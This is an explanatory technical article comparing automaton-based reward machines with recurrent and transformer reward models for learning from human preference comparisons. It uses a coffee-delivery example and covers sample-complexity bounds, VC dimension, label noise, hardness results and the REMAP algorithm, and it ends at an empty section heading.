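# Automaton and neural sequence reward models: how much preference data each needs

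## What the two kinds of reward model are and what counts as a sample

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent needs a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. For many tasks nobody can write a good rule for computing that number. Instead, developers show people two records of behaviour at a time, ask which is better, and fit a function, called a reward model, to the answers.

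Some human preferences depend on the order of events. An agent that fetches coffee and then goes to an office has made a delivery, but one that goes to the office first has not. A reward model for this preference needs some memory of the past, which is commonly built in one of two ways. An automaton reward model keeps the memory in a small, explicit set of states with transitions between them. A neural sequence reward model, which is a transformer or a recurrent network, learns to represent the memory as numbers inside the network. If someone has already picked out the events that matter, the automaton has much less to learn and so might need fewer human answers, which are slow and expensive to collect.

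### Learning a reward from comparisons

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the human feedback. They then train a policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions, to earn a high score from that model. The split lets them use ordinary supervised learning for the reward model and test it on its own. It also means that the first stage uses up human judgements, while the second uses up practice in the environment.

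The judgements are comparisons. A trajectory is a record of the states and actions an agent passed through, and a comparison is one judgement that one trajectory is better than, worse than or equal to another. Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce judgements. Most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let R(τ) be the sum of these rewards along trajectory τ. The probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₀ is then

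P(τ₁ preferred to τ₀) = exp R(τ₁) / (exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₀)),

which is a logistic function of the difference R(τ₁) − R(τ₀). Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded answers probable. In the version that Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, describe, each comparison carries a label y, which is 1 if the person preferred τ₁, 0 if the person preferred τ₀, and 0.5 for a tie. The training loss for that comparison is −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)].

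The model puts every trajectory on a single scale, so it cannot represent a judge who finds two trajectories incomparable. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, argue that such cases are common with human judges and use a partial ordering instead. The coffee example below has no incomparable pairs, so a single scale is enough.

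Writing the reward as r(s, a) imposes a more serious restriction. Such a reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot express a preference about order. Suppose a corridor has three cells, with a coffee machine at the left end, an office at the right end and the agent in the middle. One trajectory goes left to the coffee machine, back to the middle, right to the office and back again. Another visits the office first and the coffee machine second. Both contain the same four state–action pairs: left from the middle, right from the coffee machine, right from the middle and left from the office. The two reward sums are therefore equal for any r, and the Bradley–Terry probability is one half. Somebody who wants coffee delivered will always pick the first trajectory. More comparisons would not help, because no choice of r fits that preference.

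Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, make the same point with a coffee task in which the agent's position on the grid cannot by itself determine the reward. The error from using a Markovian reward anyway is sometimes tolerable. Drago and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that approximates a history-dependent utility by a Markovian reward, and they measure how much worse the resulting policy is. In the corridor, though, the approximation loses the whole distinction. Adding a "carrying coffee" flag to the state makes a Markovian reward work again, and an automaton supplies such flags systematically.

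The judge can also make ratings depend on history. Kim and colleagues point out that people watch a clip from beginning to end, so an early event can affect how they rate a later one. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) cites neuroscience research in which partly hidden internal states shape how people respond. An automaton built on facts about the task does not track the judge's mood unless somebody adds it, whereas a network trained on whole trajectories might learn some of the effect, which could help or harm the reward model.

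### The coffee task as an automaton

The running example comes from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). An agent moves around a grid of offices and breaks any decoration it steps on. Its task is to pick up coffee and deliver it to the office without stepping on a decoration, also called a hazard.

A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about a moment in a trajectory. Three propositions describe everything that matters here: coffee (the agent is at the coffee machine), office (the agent is at the office) and hazard (the agent has stepped on a decoration). The labelling function turns raw observations into the set of propositions true at each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues write it as a function of a state, an action and the next state. Three propositions give 2³ = 8 possible sets, including the empty set, and each set is one symbol of the automaton's alphabet. A trajectory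 thus becomes a string of symbols, called a word.

A Moore machine is a finite automaton with an output attached to each state. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) defines it by six items: a set of states, an initial state, an input alphabet, an output alphabet, a transition function that maps a state and a symbol to the next state, and a function that maps each state to its output. The coffee task needs four states and two output values.

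| State | Output | No proposition true | Coffee only | Office only | Coffee and office | Any of the four symbols with hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | start | has coffee | start | has coffee | failed |
| has coffee | 0 | has coffee | has coffee | delivered | delivered | failed |
| delivered | 1 | delivered | delivered | delivered | delivered | delivered |
| failed | 0 | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

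The word "coffee, office" takes the machine from *start* to *has coffee* and then to *delivered*, with a final output of 1. The word "office, coffee" leaves it in *start* after the first symbol and in *has coffee* after the second, with a final output of 0. A teacher who follows this machine prefers the first word. The word "coffee, hazard, office" ends in *failed*, also with a final output of 0, so the teacher ranks it equal to "office, coffee", although an agent in *has coffee* could still finish the job and one in *failed* could not.

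The automaton needs at least four states. The delivered state has a different output from the others. The other three all output 0, but they respond differently to later symbols: adding "office" leads to a delivery only from the has coffee state, and adding "coffee, office" leads to one from the start state but never from the failed state. By convention, if coffee and office are true together at the start, the agent still needs to visit the office later, and a hazard after delivery does no harm because the task is over. On a grid where each cell holds at most one thing, combined symbols never appear in the data, so comparisons from that grid cannot determine the half of the table's 32 entries that belong to those symbols.

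A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads propositions and outputs rewards. In the simple form that Toro Icarte and colleagues use for most of their tasks, it is a Mealy machine, which attaches rewards to transitions, whereas a Moore machine attaches them to states. The coffee reward machine gives 1 on the transition from has coffee to delivered and 0 on every other transition. Parac and colleagues use a newer definition with one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for unrecoverable failure, which here are delivered and failed. Mealy and Moore machines can be converted into each other, but the choice affects the score of a whole trajectory. Adding up the Moore outputs at every step would favour a trajectory that reaches delivered early and stays there. Using only the output after the last symbol, or adding up the transition rewards, avoids this.

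Adding the machine's state to the environment's state makes the reward Markovian again. The machine's state generalizes the flag that was missing in the corridor example. But the machine's table is finite, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has reached a given state.

A recurrent network would score the same two words by updating a vector after each symbol and computing the score from the final vector, which can differ between "coffee, office" and "office, coffee". A transformer would take in the whole word, with each symbol's position marked, and compute a learned mixture of the current and earlier symbols at every step. Preference Transformer turns those mixtures into rewards and adds them up with learned weights. Either network's score then replaces R in the Bradley–Terry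 formula.

Recurrent networks and transformers differ in how well they learn to track state. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained networks to report the current state of a hidden automaton, with the true state as the label at every step. A GRU, a type of recurrent network, did this with accuracy 1.00, even on strings four times as long as those in training. On parity, which requires tracking whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, a plain transformer's accuracy fell to 0.54 on the longer strings, about chance. Because these networks learned from the states themselves, a far richer signal than comparisons, the results show how well each architecture generalizes to longer strings but not how many comparisons it needs.

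### Four quantities behind "sample efficiency"

"Sample efficiency" has no fixed unit in this literature. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the phrase only for training steps and calls the efficient use of human answers "feedback-efficiency". *UBP2* (2026) applies "sample-efficiency" to human feedback. A more theoretical paper, *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023), separates the number of queries from computing time and from regret, the reward an agent forgoes while it learns. Comparing automata with neural networks requires four separate counts.

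The number of comparisons answered by a person matters most. Unless another unit is named, sample efficiency means how few of these comparisons a model needs to reach a given accuracy.

The number of distinct sequences compared can be much smaller than the number of comparisons. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) spells out that N trajectories allow up to N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, so a small collection of trajectories can yield a very large dataset. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) describes an experiment that saved 500 trajectories from the first million environment steps and sampled 100,000 comparisons from them. The size of that experiment could be given as 500 trajectories, 100,000 comparisons or a million environment steps. A person would need about 280 hours to answer the comparisons at ten seconds each.

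Many of those answers may also be redundant, and the coffee task is an extreme example. Suppose a consistent teacher judges 500 trajectories, one of which is known to be a successful delivery. The teacher compares each of the other 499 with it. A tie means the other trajectory is also a delivery, and a loss means it is not. Those 499 answers determine the results for all 124,750 possible pairs. A learner that picks its comparisons well could therefore look hundreds of times more efficient than one given random pairs, even if both used the same reward model. There is less redundancy in tasks with many output values, because the teacher must sort the trajectories, and repeating some comparisons is useful when the teacher is noisy.

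In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a sequence that it gets wrong. REMAP, the algorithm of Hsiung and colleagues for learning automata from comparisons, relies on these queries, and in their analysis the teacher also supplies the correct output for the returned sequence. A person can't check an automaton on infinitely many sequences, so in practice the teacher tests a random sample, and one query can involve many judgements. By Hsiung and colleagues' formula, the first query takes at least 74 sequences if the final automaton is to misclassify no more than 5% of sequences, with 95% confidence. Later queries take more. If a person does the checking, each of these judgements should be counted as a sample.

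The remaining count is environment steps, the moves an agent makes while it gathers trajectories or trains its policy. Taking more steps can reduce the number of human answers needed. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for instance, designs the collection of trajectories so that learning the reward afterwards takes less human feedback. But a method can also reduce environment steps without changing the number of comparisons.

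The best-known gains from reward machines are of this kind. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the agent the finished reward machine and let it reuse experience. Suppose the agent reaches the office before it has any coffee. It can use the table to work out what the same step would have earned in the "has coffee" state, so it learns the way to the office before it has found the coffee machine. In the coffee task, each real step gives the agent two training examples, one for each state in which the task is unfinished. On the office grid, this method learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm, which had the same machine state as an input but got only one training example from each step. Neither agent used any comparisons, because the reward was available from the start. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025)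 also reports faster learning on office tasks when its algorithms receive the reward machine's structure, with averages as low as 7,300 steps for one of them. That figure also measures how quickly an agent learns to use a known reward.

Learning the reward machine does not by itself change what counts as a sample. Parac and colleagues learn a reward machine from noisy observations and beat a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning. Their system gets direct feedback on single trajectories, since each of the agent's own episodes comes with a signal for success, failure or neither. The result supports the idea that explicit memory helps an agent learn to act, but it gives little evidence of how many pairs of trajectories a person would have to compare.

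### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A test of whether automata need fewer comparisons has to hold four things equal.

Both models should learn from the same comparisons. If an automaton learner chooses its questions while a network receives random pairs, the result combines the effect of the model with the effect of the choice of questions, and the 499 answers above show how large the second effect can be. One can give both models a fixed dataset or let both choose their questions, but the two designs measure different things.

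Both reward models should have the same access to propositions, so either both should receive the same symbols or both should start from the same raw observations. An automaton that receives the symbol "coffee" has a large advantage over a transformer that receives pixels, but much of that advantage comes from the labelling function. *DeepDFA* (2026) compares three methods with unequal knowledge: reward machines, recurrent networks, and a hybrid that is given the automaton but must learn to recognise its symbols in raw observations. With frequent rewards, the reward machines always reached the maximum and the hybrid came close. With sparse rewards, the hybrid did only slightly better than the recurrent network on some tasks. This comparison suits the paper's aim of testing how far the hybrid can make up for missing knowledge, but it cannot isolate the effect of the automaton's form.

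The test set should be the same too. A model needs no memory to rank "coffee, office" above "hazard", since a penalty for hazards is enough, so every model would score well on a test set full of such pairs. The two kinds of reward model should perform differently on pairs whose trajectories differ only in the order of events, and on trajectories longer than those in training. Both models should also be evaluated with the same measure, because the share of held-out comparisons a reward model predicts correctly is a different measure from the success of a policy trained on it.

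Equal tuning is the easiest condition to neglect. Kim and colleagues found that their transformer reward usually led to better policies than a Markovian one. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a feed-forward network with a Markovian reward did better than Preference Transformer in its experiments. It attributes this to the transformer performing poorly on trajectories longer than those it trained on, and to a spurious periodic pattern that appears in the reward when a 1,000-step trajectory is cut into 200-step pieces. Since two groups can rank the same two architectures in opposite orders, a single comparison between an automaton and a network would be weak evidence if one of them were only lightly tuned.

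Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that meets all four conditions on preference data. Kim and colleagues train recurrent, transformer and Markovian models on the same human comparisons, but they do not train an automaton. Hsiung and colleagues learn automata from comparisons but report no neural model to compare them with.

*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward learned from preferences with a reward machine and reports that the learned reward often does better, but it doesn't test how much preference data each needs. The preferences come from a known automaton, which ranks trajectories by how many subgoals the agent has completed in the right order and how near it is to the next one. The learned reward also receives the automaton's current state as an input, so it doesn't need to learn what to remember. The reward machine isn't learned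 from comparisons; its rewards are set by hand, at +1 for progress and −0.1 for each step. The paper emphasizes reward per cumulative environment step.

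## What learning theory predicts about how many comparisons each needs

Without an experiment that trains both kinds of model on the same preferences, the main reason to expect a difference comes from learning theory, which gives the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy. This number can be worked out for automata mostly by counting, but it is much harder to derive for networks, and the results are less informative about what happens in practice.

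### Counting the possible automata

Consider Moore machines with n states, k output values and an alphabet Σ of |Σ| symbols. The transition table has n|Σ| entries, each of which can be any of the n states, and each state can have any of the k outputs. If H is the set of all such machines, then

|H| ≤ n^(n|Σ|) · k^n.

Each machine's final outputs determine its answer to every comparison, so learning a machine from comparisons amounts to choosing one rule from a finite list.

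Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, give the standard argument for finite lists. Suppose that the teacher's answers follow some machine in H without mistakes, and that the pairs are independent random draws from some distribution. Call a machine bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of such pairs wrong. A bad machine agrees with one random answer with probability below 1 − ε, and with m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than |H| bad machines, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m answers is below |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives

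m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With m comparisons, any machine consistent with all the answers has an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of how the learner finds it or which consistent machine it returns. The formula does not depend on trajectory length.

The coffee task has four states, eight symbols and two outputs, so |H| is at most 4³² · 2⁴ = 2⁶⁸, whose natural logarithm is 47.1. For ε = δ = 0.05 the formula gives 20 × (47.1 + 3.0), or about 1,000 comparisons. At ten seconds each, these would take one person just under three hours. The table below shows the results under different assumptions.

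| Assumptions | Natural logarithm of the number of machines | Comparisons for ε = δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee task: 4 states, 3 propositions | 47.1 | 1,000 |
| 20 states, 3 propositions | 493 | 9,900 |
| 4 states, 10 propositions, any transition table | 5,681 | 114,000 |
| 4 states, 3 propositions, never two true at once | 25.0 | 560 |
| 4 states, 10 propositions, at most two rules per state | 32.5 | 710 |

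An automaton with five times as many states needs about ten times as many comparisons. The number of comparisons grows faster with added propositions, because each one doubles the alphabet and a machine with an unrestricted table can react differently to each of the 1,024 symbols that ten propositions produce.

Few real tasks need such a table. In the last row, each state has an ordered list of at most two rules of the form "if this proposition is true, go to that state", and the machine stays in its current state if neither rule applies. The coffee machine fits this format because its two unfinished states each need only one rule for hazards and one for progress. Each rule slot has 10 × 4 + 1 = 41 possible contents, so there are 41⁸ · 2⁴ machines. The bound is lower than the one for an unrestricted table with three propositions.

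All these figures are upper bounds that hold even for the least favourable distribution of pairs and the worst choice among the consistent machines. They are also inflated by counting the same behaviour several times. In a four-state machine, for example, renaming the three states other than the start state changes the table but none of the answers. Correcting for this lowers the bound by 36 comparisons with four states and about 790 with twenty. How much lower the true number could be depends on how the learner gets its data. An answer with three possible values carries at most 1.58 bits, so identifying an arbitrary four-state machine exactly takes at least about 41 answers, even if the learner picks every question perfectly.

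The guarantee is weaker than it looks in other respects. If 2% of trajectories are deliveries, then 96% of random pairs are ties, and a machine that always outputs 0 meets the 5% error target. If pairs that differ only in the order of events make up 1% of the data, ε must be well below 0.01 for the guarantee to cover them, and at ε = 0.001 the bound for the coffee task is about 50,000 comparisons. The pairs must also be independent, and a pool of 500 trajectories contains only 250 pairs with no trajectory in common. Sampling 100,000 comparisons from that pool guarantees accuracy on other pairs from the pool, but not on new trajectories.

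### The price of not knowing the propositions or the size

So far the designers have known which three propositions matter. If they know only that three of 20 candidates matter, there are 1,140 ways to choose the three, so the list of possible machines becomes 1,140 times as long. The formula depends on the logarithm of that length, so the designers need 20 × ln 1140, or about 140, more comparisons.

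This requires few comparisons only under the assumption that few propositions matter. If a learner treated all 20 as relevant and used an unrestricted table, the table would have to cover more than a million symbols, and the bound would be about 116 million comparisons. The two-rule format makes a similar assumption without requiring anyone to specify how many propositions are relevant, and its bound rises only from 710 to about 820 with 20 candidates.

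Not knowing the number of states adds even fewer comparisons. If the designers know only that the machine has at most N states, they can divide the allowed failure probability δ equally among the N possible sizes. This adds (1/ε) ln N comparisons, or 60 for N = 20, provided the learner returns the smallest machine that fits the answers. On the coffee task, such a learner needs about 1,060 comparisons even when the designers allow for up to 20 states. If the learner can return any machine with up to 20 states that fits the answers, the bound is 9,900 comparisons.

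Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks*, removes the limit N by giving machines of size n a share of 2^(−n). Doing the same in the counting bound adds n ln 2 to the logarithm, or about 55 comparisons for a four-state machine. A good guess at the size therefore saves few comparisons, as long as the learner finds the smallest machine.

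When nobody can list the candidate propositions and the learner has to find them in raw observations such as camera images, it needs a detector for each one, and the detectors' capacity adds to the automaton's. Suppose that each of three detectors is a small network with 1,000 weights at 16 bits each. Together they have a capacity of 48,000 bits, compared with 68 for the automaton. The bound rises to about 670,000 comparisons, nearly all of them due to the detectors. Most of the automaton's advantage in this theory therefore depends on getting the propositions from a source other than the comparisons, such as a programmer, separate labels or an existing vision system.

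### The capacity of automata, recurrent networks and transformers

The same counting method applies to a neural network. A network with 10,000 weights at 16 bits each has 2^160,000 possible settings, which gives a bound of 2.2 million comparisons at ε = δ = 0.05. But this counts every setting as a separate rule, even though many settings give the same answers. The bound also becomes infinite if the weights are real numbers.

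The usual remedy is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples to which a class of yes-or-no rules can give every possible combination of answers. A class with VC dimension d needs on the order of d/ε examples for its hardest task, and that many are enough for any task, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

For automata with two outputs, the VC dimension is close to the simple count. Ishigami and Tani (1993), in *The VC-Dimensions of Finite Automata with N States*, show that it is (|Σ| − 1 + o(1)) n log n, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. They specify that the logarithm is base 2 in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimensions of finite automata with n states*. Without the vanishing term, the formula for eight symbols gives 56 for four states and 605 for twenty, compared with 68 and 712 bits from the count, so better counting would lower the estimates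 only a little.

The result for labelled strings also applies to comparisons. If the machines can label d strings in every possible way, one string can be fixed at output 0 and used as a reference. Comparing each of the other d − 1 strings with it can then produce every combination of wins and ties, so comparisons have a capacity of at least d − 1.

Ishigami and Tani also treat commutative automata, whose output does not depend on the order of the symbols. The VC dimension of these automata is only about n. With 20 states and eight symbols, it is about 20, compared with 605 when order can matter. The difference measures how much harder it is to learn preferences about order.

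For networks, the bounds depend on the type of unit and the length of the sequence. The recurrent entries in the next table come from *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Koiran and Sontag, 1996). *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyses transformers with hard attention, in which each position uses only the highest-scoring earlier positions. Transformers in practical use have softmax attention, which mixes all visible positions with smoothly varying weights. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds for these. In the table, w is the number of weights, T the length of the sequence, L the number of layers and s the number of symbols, and all entries omit constant factors.

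| Class of rules | Capacity is at least | Capacity is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton with n states | s n log n | s n log n |
| Recurrent network, on-off units | w log(T/w) | w² + w log(wT) |
| Recurrent network, sigmoid units | wT | w⁴T² |
| Transformer, hard attention | Lw log(wT/L) | Lw log(wT) |
| Transformer of fixed size, softmax attention | T | T⁴ |

Only the automaton's capacity is independent of T. A recurrent network with on-off units comes closest to this independence because u such units have at most 2^u joint states, so on a finite alphabet the network is itself a finite automaton. Sigmoid units can store information in the exact value of a real number, and longer sequences let the network use more of that information.

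The bounds for the networks people train in practice are also very loose. For a sigmoid recurrent network with 1,000 weights and 50 steps, the lower bound is 50,000 and the upper bound is 2.5 × 10¹⁵, ignoring constants. For a softmax transformer, doubling the length T doubles the lower bound and multiplies the upper bound by 16. This fourth-power growth comes from the proof, in which attention contributes one exponential for each pair of positions, on the order of T² in total, and the method squares that number. Dooley and colleagues get their lower bound by adjusting how the transformer encodes positions so that it can compute any function of the number of 1s in a string. Those functions ignore order, so we can infer little from the bound about preferences over sequences of events.

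Even tight bounds of this kind would be poor predictors of how many comparisons a trained network needs. A lower bound shows only that some function in the class is hard to learn, and a large network can compute functions far more complicated than coffee delivery requires. An upper bound has to cover every network that fits the data, including one that reproduces the training answers and is wrong everywhere else, whereas gradient training favors some of these networks over others.

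Allchin trained a GRU and a transformer to track automata, and the transformer was the one that failed on longer strings. The capacities in the table might suggest the opposite result, since capacity grows faster with length for a sigmoid recurrent network than for a hard-attention transformer. The test doesn't cleanly refute the VC bounds, which apply only when test strings come from the same distribution as the training strings, but it does show that capacity leaves out something important about how each architecture learns.

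Theorists have tried to capture some of this by limiting the size of the weights instead of their number. Yang and colleagues describe earlier bounds of this type that do not depend on sequence length, though one of them grows exponentially with depth.

Another approach is to look at what the learner returns. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, restate the theorem, known as Occam's razor, that a learner succeeds if it always finds a rule that fits the data and has a description sufficiently shorter than the data. If training always produced a network equivalent to some rule with a 1,000-bit description, about 14,000 comparisons would be enough at ε = δ = 0.05, however many weights the network had. Whether training on order-dependent preferences produces such networks is an empirical question. The theoretical guarantee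 is much better for the automaton, but that doesn't mean a network will need hundreds of times as many comparisons.

### When some of the answers are wrong

People make mistakes, and a single wrong answer can leave no machine consistent with the data. Angluin and Laird therefore consider a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. In their model each answer is wrong independently with probability η, which is below one half. The correct rule disagrees with a fraction η of the answers on average. A rule with error rate d disagrees with a fraction η + d(1 − 2η). Bad rules thus stand out by at least ε(1 − 2η), and the learner needs enough data to see that gap for every machine on the list. Their proof gives

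m = 2 / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) × ln(2|H|/δ).

If η is unknown, any upper bound on it below one half can take its place. The argument also works for comparisons with ties, because a second possible wrong answer only makes a bad machine easier to detect.

For the coffee task, the formula gives about 64,000 comparisons when 10% of answers are wrong and 113,000 when 20% are. It gives 41,000 even for η = 0, so much of the increase from 1,000 is due to the proof rather than to noise. Angluin and Laird mention that Laird improved the bound to depend on 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the improved bound to any class of finite VC dimension and shows that it is close to the best possible. Under this bound, noise multiplies the number of comparisons by roughly 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.6 when 10% of answers are wrong, 2.8 at 20% and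 25 at 40%. The factor is the same for every class of rules, so in theory random mistakes don't change the ratio between automaton and network.

Real mistakes are less uniform. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person makes more of them when the two scores are close. With enough data, the learner can still find the correct rule if every kind of pair gets the right answer more than half the time, because that rule still has the fewest expected disagreements with the answers. Otherwise, the learner can settle on a wrong rule. In an example from Angluin and Laird, one type of case makes up 10% of the data and gets the wrong label 60% of the time, and a wrong rule fits better than the correct one even though most labels are right. A judge who tends to forget what happened early in a clip could cause the same problem when the preference depends on the order of events.

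The formula also doesn't cover mistakes in the propositions. If a detector misses the coffee machine, the word is wrong even though the answer is right. Angluin and Laird point out that such errors change the distribution of examples, so even a correct analysis would measure accuracy on the corrupted words.

### Enough data but no fast way to use it

All these guarantees assume that the learner can find a machine that fits. Choosing three propositions out of 20 takes only 140 comparisons, but a straightforward learner would have to run 1,140 separate searches, each of which may be hard. Finding the smallest automaton that agrees with a given set of comparisons is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Angluin and Laird prove that minimizing disagreements is NP-complete even for rules that only check whether certain facts are all true. Drago and colleagues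 show that when some trajectories are incomparable, representing the preferences with as few separate scores as possible is also NP-hard.

Kearns and Valiant prove that training a network instead of an automaton doesn't avoid the problem in general. They consider automata that accept only strings of one fixed length. A fast algorithm that learned all such automata of moderate size from random labelled examples, with accuracy even slightly better than guessing, could also be used to break the RSA cryptosystem and factor a large family of integers. The result holds for any form of output that a computer can evaluate quickly, including the weights of a transformer.

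In the proof, the learner is an eavesdropper. Anyone with the public key can encrypt as many messages as they like, and each message paired with its encrypted form is an example of how to decrypt. The owner of the private key can decrypt with a short procedure, so a compact rule exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to determine it. If a fast learner could find that rule, it could read messages without the private key. Kearns and Valiant choose cryptographic functions for which decryption with the private key is simple enough to turn into a small automaton.

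Comparisons don't help with this. Anyone with labelled strings can pair them to make comparisons, and can turn accurate predictions of comparisons back into labels by comparing each new string with one whose label is known. A fast and accurate algorithm for learning from random comparisons would therefore also learn quickly from labels.

The theorem assumes that factoring and related problems are hard, which cryptographers have never proved. Recent advances in AI have made people less sure of such assumptions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's published results do not concern RSA and that talk of a fast factoring algorithm is only a rumour. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, OpenAI and Anthropic have also made cryptographic discoveries that they have not published,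 but no deployed systems are known to be broken. A fast factoring algorithm would invalidate this argument that automata are hard to learn, but it would not by itself provide a fast way to learn them.

Learning can still succeed in practice, because the result rules out only a method that is fast for every automaton and every distribution. The hard cases are automata that encode ciphers, and a four-state coffee task does not. The result also applies only to learners that use random examples. Kearns and Valiant note that automata become learnable in polynomial time if the learner can ask for the label of any string, an idea that REMAP adapts to comparisons.

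### From predicting comparisons to acting well

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, count the human answers needed for an agent trained on a reward model to behave well. Their method keeps every reward function that fits the answers so far. When the agent needs a reward for a trajectory, a person is consulted only if the remaining functions disagree about it, and then compares the trajectory with a fixed reference several times. The number of answers grows with the square of the reward class's eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of trajectories in which the reward of each one can't be predicted from the rewards of the earlier ones. It does not grow with the number of environment steps the agent takes.

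The eluder dimension is small when the automaton is supplied. If the designers specify the coffee machine's transitions, only the 32 rewards have to be learned. A trajectory's total reward is a linear function of how often it uses each transition, so the eluder dimension is about 32, up to logarithmic factors. A reward class with a separate value for every history of ten symbols would have 8¹⁰ unknown values, which is more than a billion.

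Wang and colleagues prove that even error-free comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined, because they show the order of the rewards but not the distances between them. Suppose a person prefers coffee on time to late coffee, and late coffee to none. These preferences don't determine whether a guaranteed late delivery is better than an even chance of coffee on time or no coffee. Some randomness in the answers helps if the learner knows how it depends on the scores, because a 73% preference then indicates a smaller gap than a 95% preference. The problem does not arise with only two outputs, as in the coffee task, where the agent maximizes its chance of a delivery.

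When the transitions are unknown, the eluder dimension can be enormous. Suppose a task gives a reward only after one particular sequence of 18 symbols from an alphabet of eight. A 20-state automaton can represent it, with 18 states for progress so far, one for success and one for failure. But there are 8¹⁸ possible target sequences, about 18 quadrillion, and each failed attempt rules out only one. The counting bound of 9,900 comparisons still holds, but it doesn't help here. Random trajectories almost never contain the target, so a machine that always outputs 0 predicts nearly every comparison correctly while giving an agent nothing to learn from. If the teacher also prefers trajectories that have completed more of the sequence, the learner can find the right symbol at each step with at most seven comparisons among the eight possible continuations, and the whole sequence with at most 126.

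## Automata learned by choosing which sequences to compare

Most of the bounds so far apply to a learner that receives random comparisons. A learner that chooses which sequences to compare can need far fewer, as the search for the 18-symbol sequence showed. REMAP chooses its comparisons using an adaptation of an older algorithm called L*.

### From L* to REMAP

L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns an automaton with two outputs from equivalence queries and from membership queries, which return the output of a single sequence. In the smallest correct automaton, two beginnings of sequences lead to the same state exactly when every continuation gives them the same output. L* therefore keeps a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each continuation tried so far, fills each cell with a membership query, and treats beginnings with identical rows as one state. When an equivalence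 query produces a counterexample, L* adds it and all its beginnings as rows, which leads it to separate states it had wrongly joined.

A comparison doesn't give the output of either sequence, so REMAP can't fill the cells this way. Instead, Hsiung and colleagues put a variable in each cell to stand for the unknown output. The learner then works through five steps.

1. It sorts the new sequences with quicksort. It picks one at random, has the teacher compare the rest with it, and repeats this within the better group and the worse group. It merges the result into the list of sequences it has already sorted.
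2. It unifies the variables. Sequences that tie have the same output, so they share one variable from then on.
3. It checks that the table is consistent and closed. In a consistent table, beginnings with identical rows still have identical rows after any further symbol. If two of them don't, the learner adds a column that separates them. In a closed table, adding one symbol to a listed beginning always gives a row that some listed beginning already has. If it gives a new row, the learner lists that beginning too. Both repairs create new sequences to sort.
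4. A constraint solver assigns an output value to each variable so that all the recorded inequalities hold.
5. The learner submits the resulting automaton as an equivalence query. If it is wrong, the learner adds the counterexample to the table as L* does and records its true output.

In a version of the coffee task with no hazards and only two symbols, coffee and office, the learner starts by comparing the empty sequence, "coffee" and "office". All three tie, so the table has one variable and the automaton has one state. The solver has to guess the output. If it guesses 0, the teacher returns "coffee, office" with its true output of 1.

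The learner adds this sequence and its prefixes to the table and sorts the sequences again. They now fall into two groups, one with a lower output x and one with a higher output y. The empty sequence and "coffee" both have output x, but adding "office" to the end of each gives x for one and y for the other. This makes the table inconsistent, so the learner adds a column for "office" and sorts four more sequences.

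| Beginning | Output as it stands | Output with "office" added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | x | x | start |
| coffee | x | y | has coffee |
| coffee, office | y | y | delivered |
| office | x | x | start |
| coffee, coffee | x | y | has coffee |
| coffee, office, coffee | y | y | delivered |
| coffee, office, office | y | y | delivered |

The first three rows are the listed beginnings, and the other four extend them by one symbol. The table is now closed and consistent, and it has three distinct rows, so the automaton has three states. The solver's constraints are that y is 1 and x is lower, so x must be 0. The teacher confirms the automaton at the second equivalence query. The whole process used 11 distinct sequences.

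### How many questions REMAP asks

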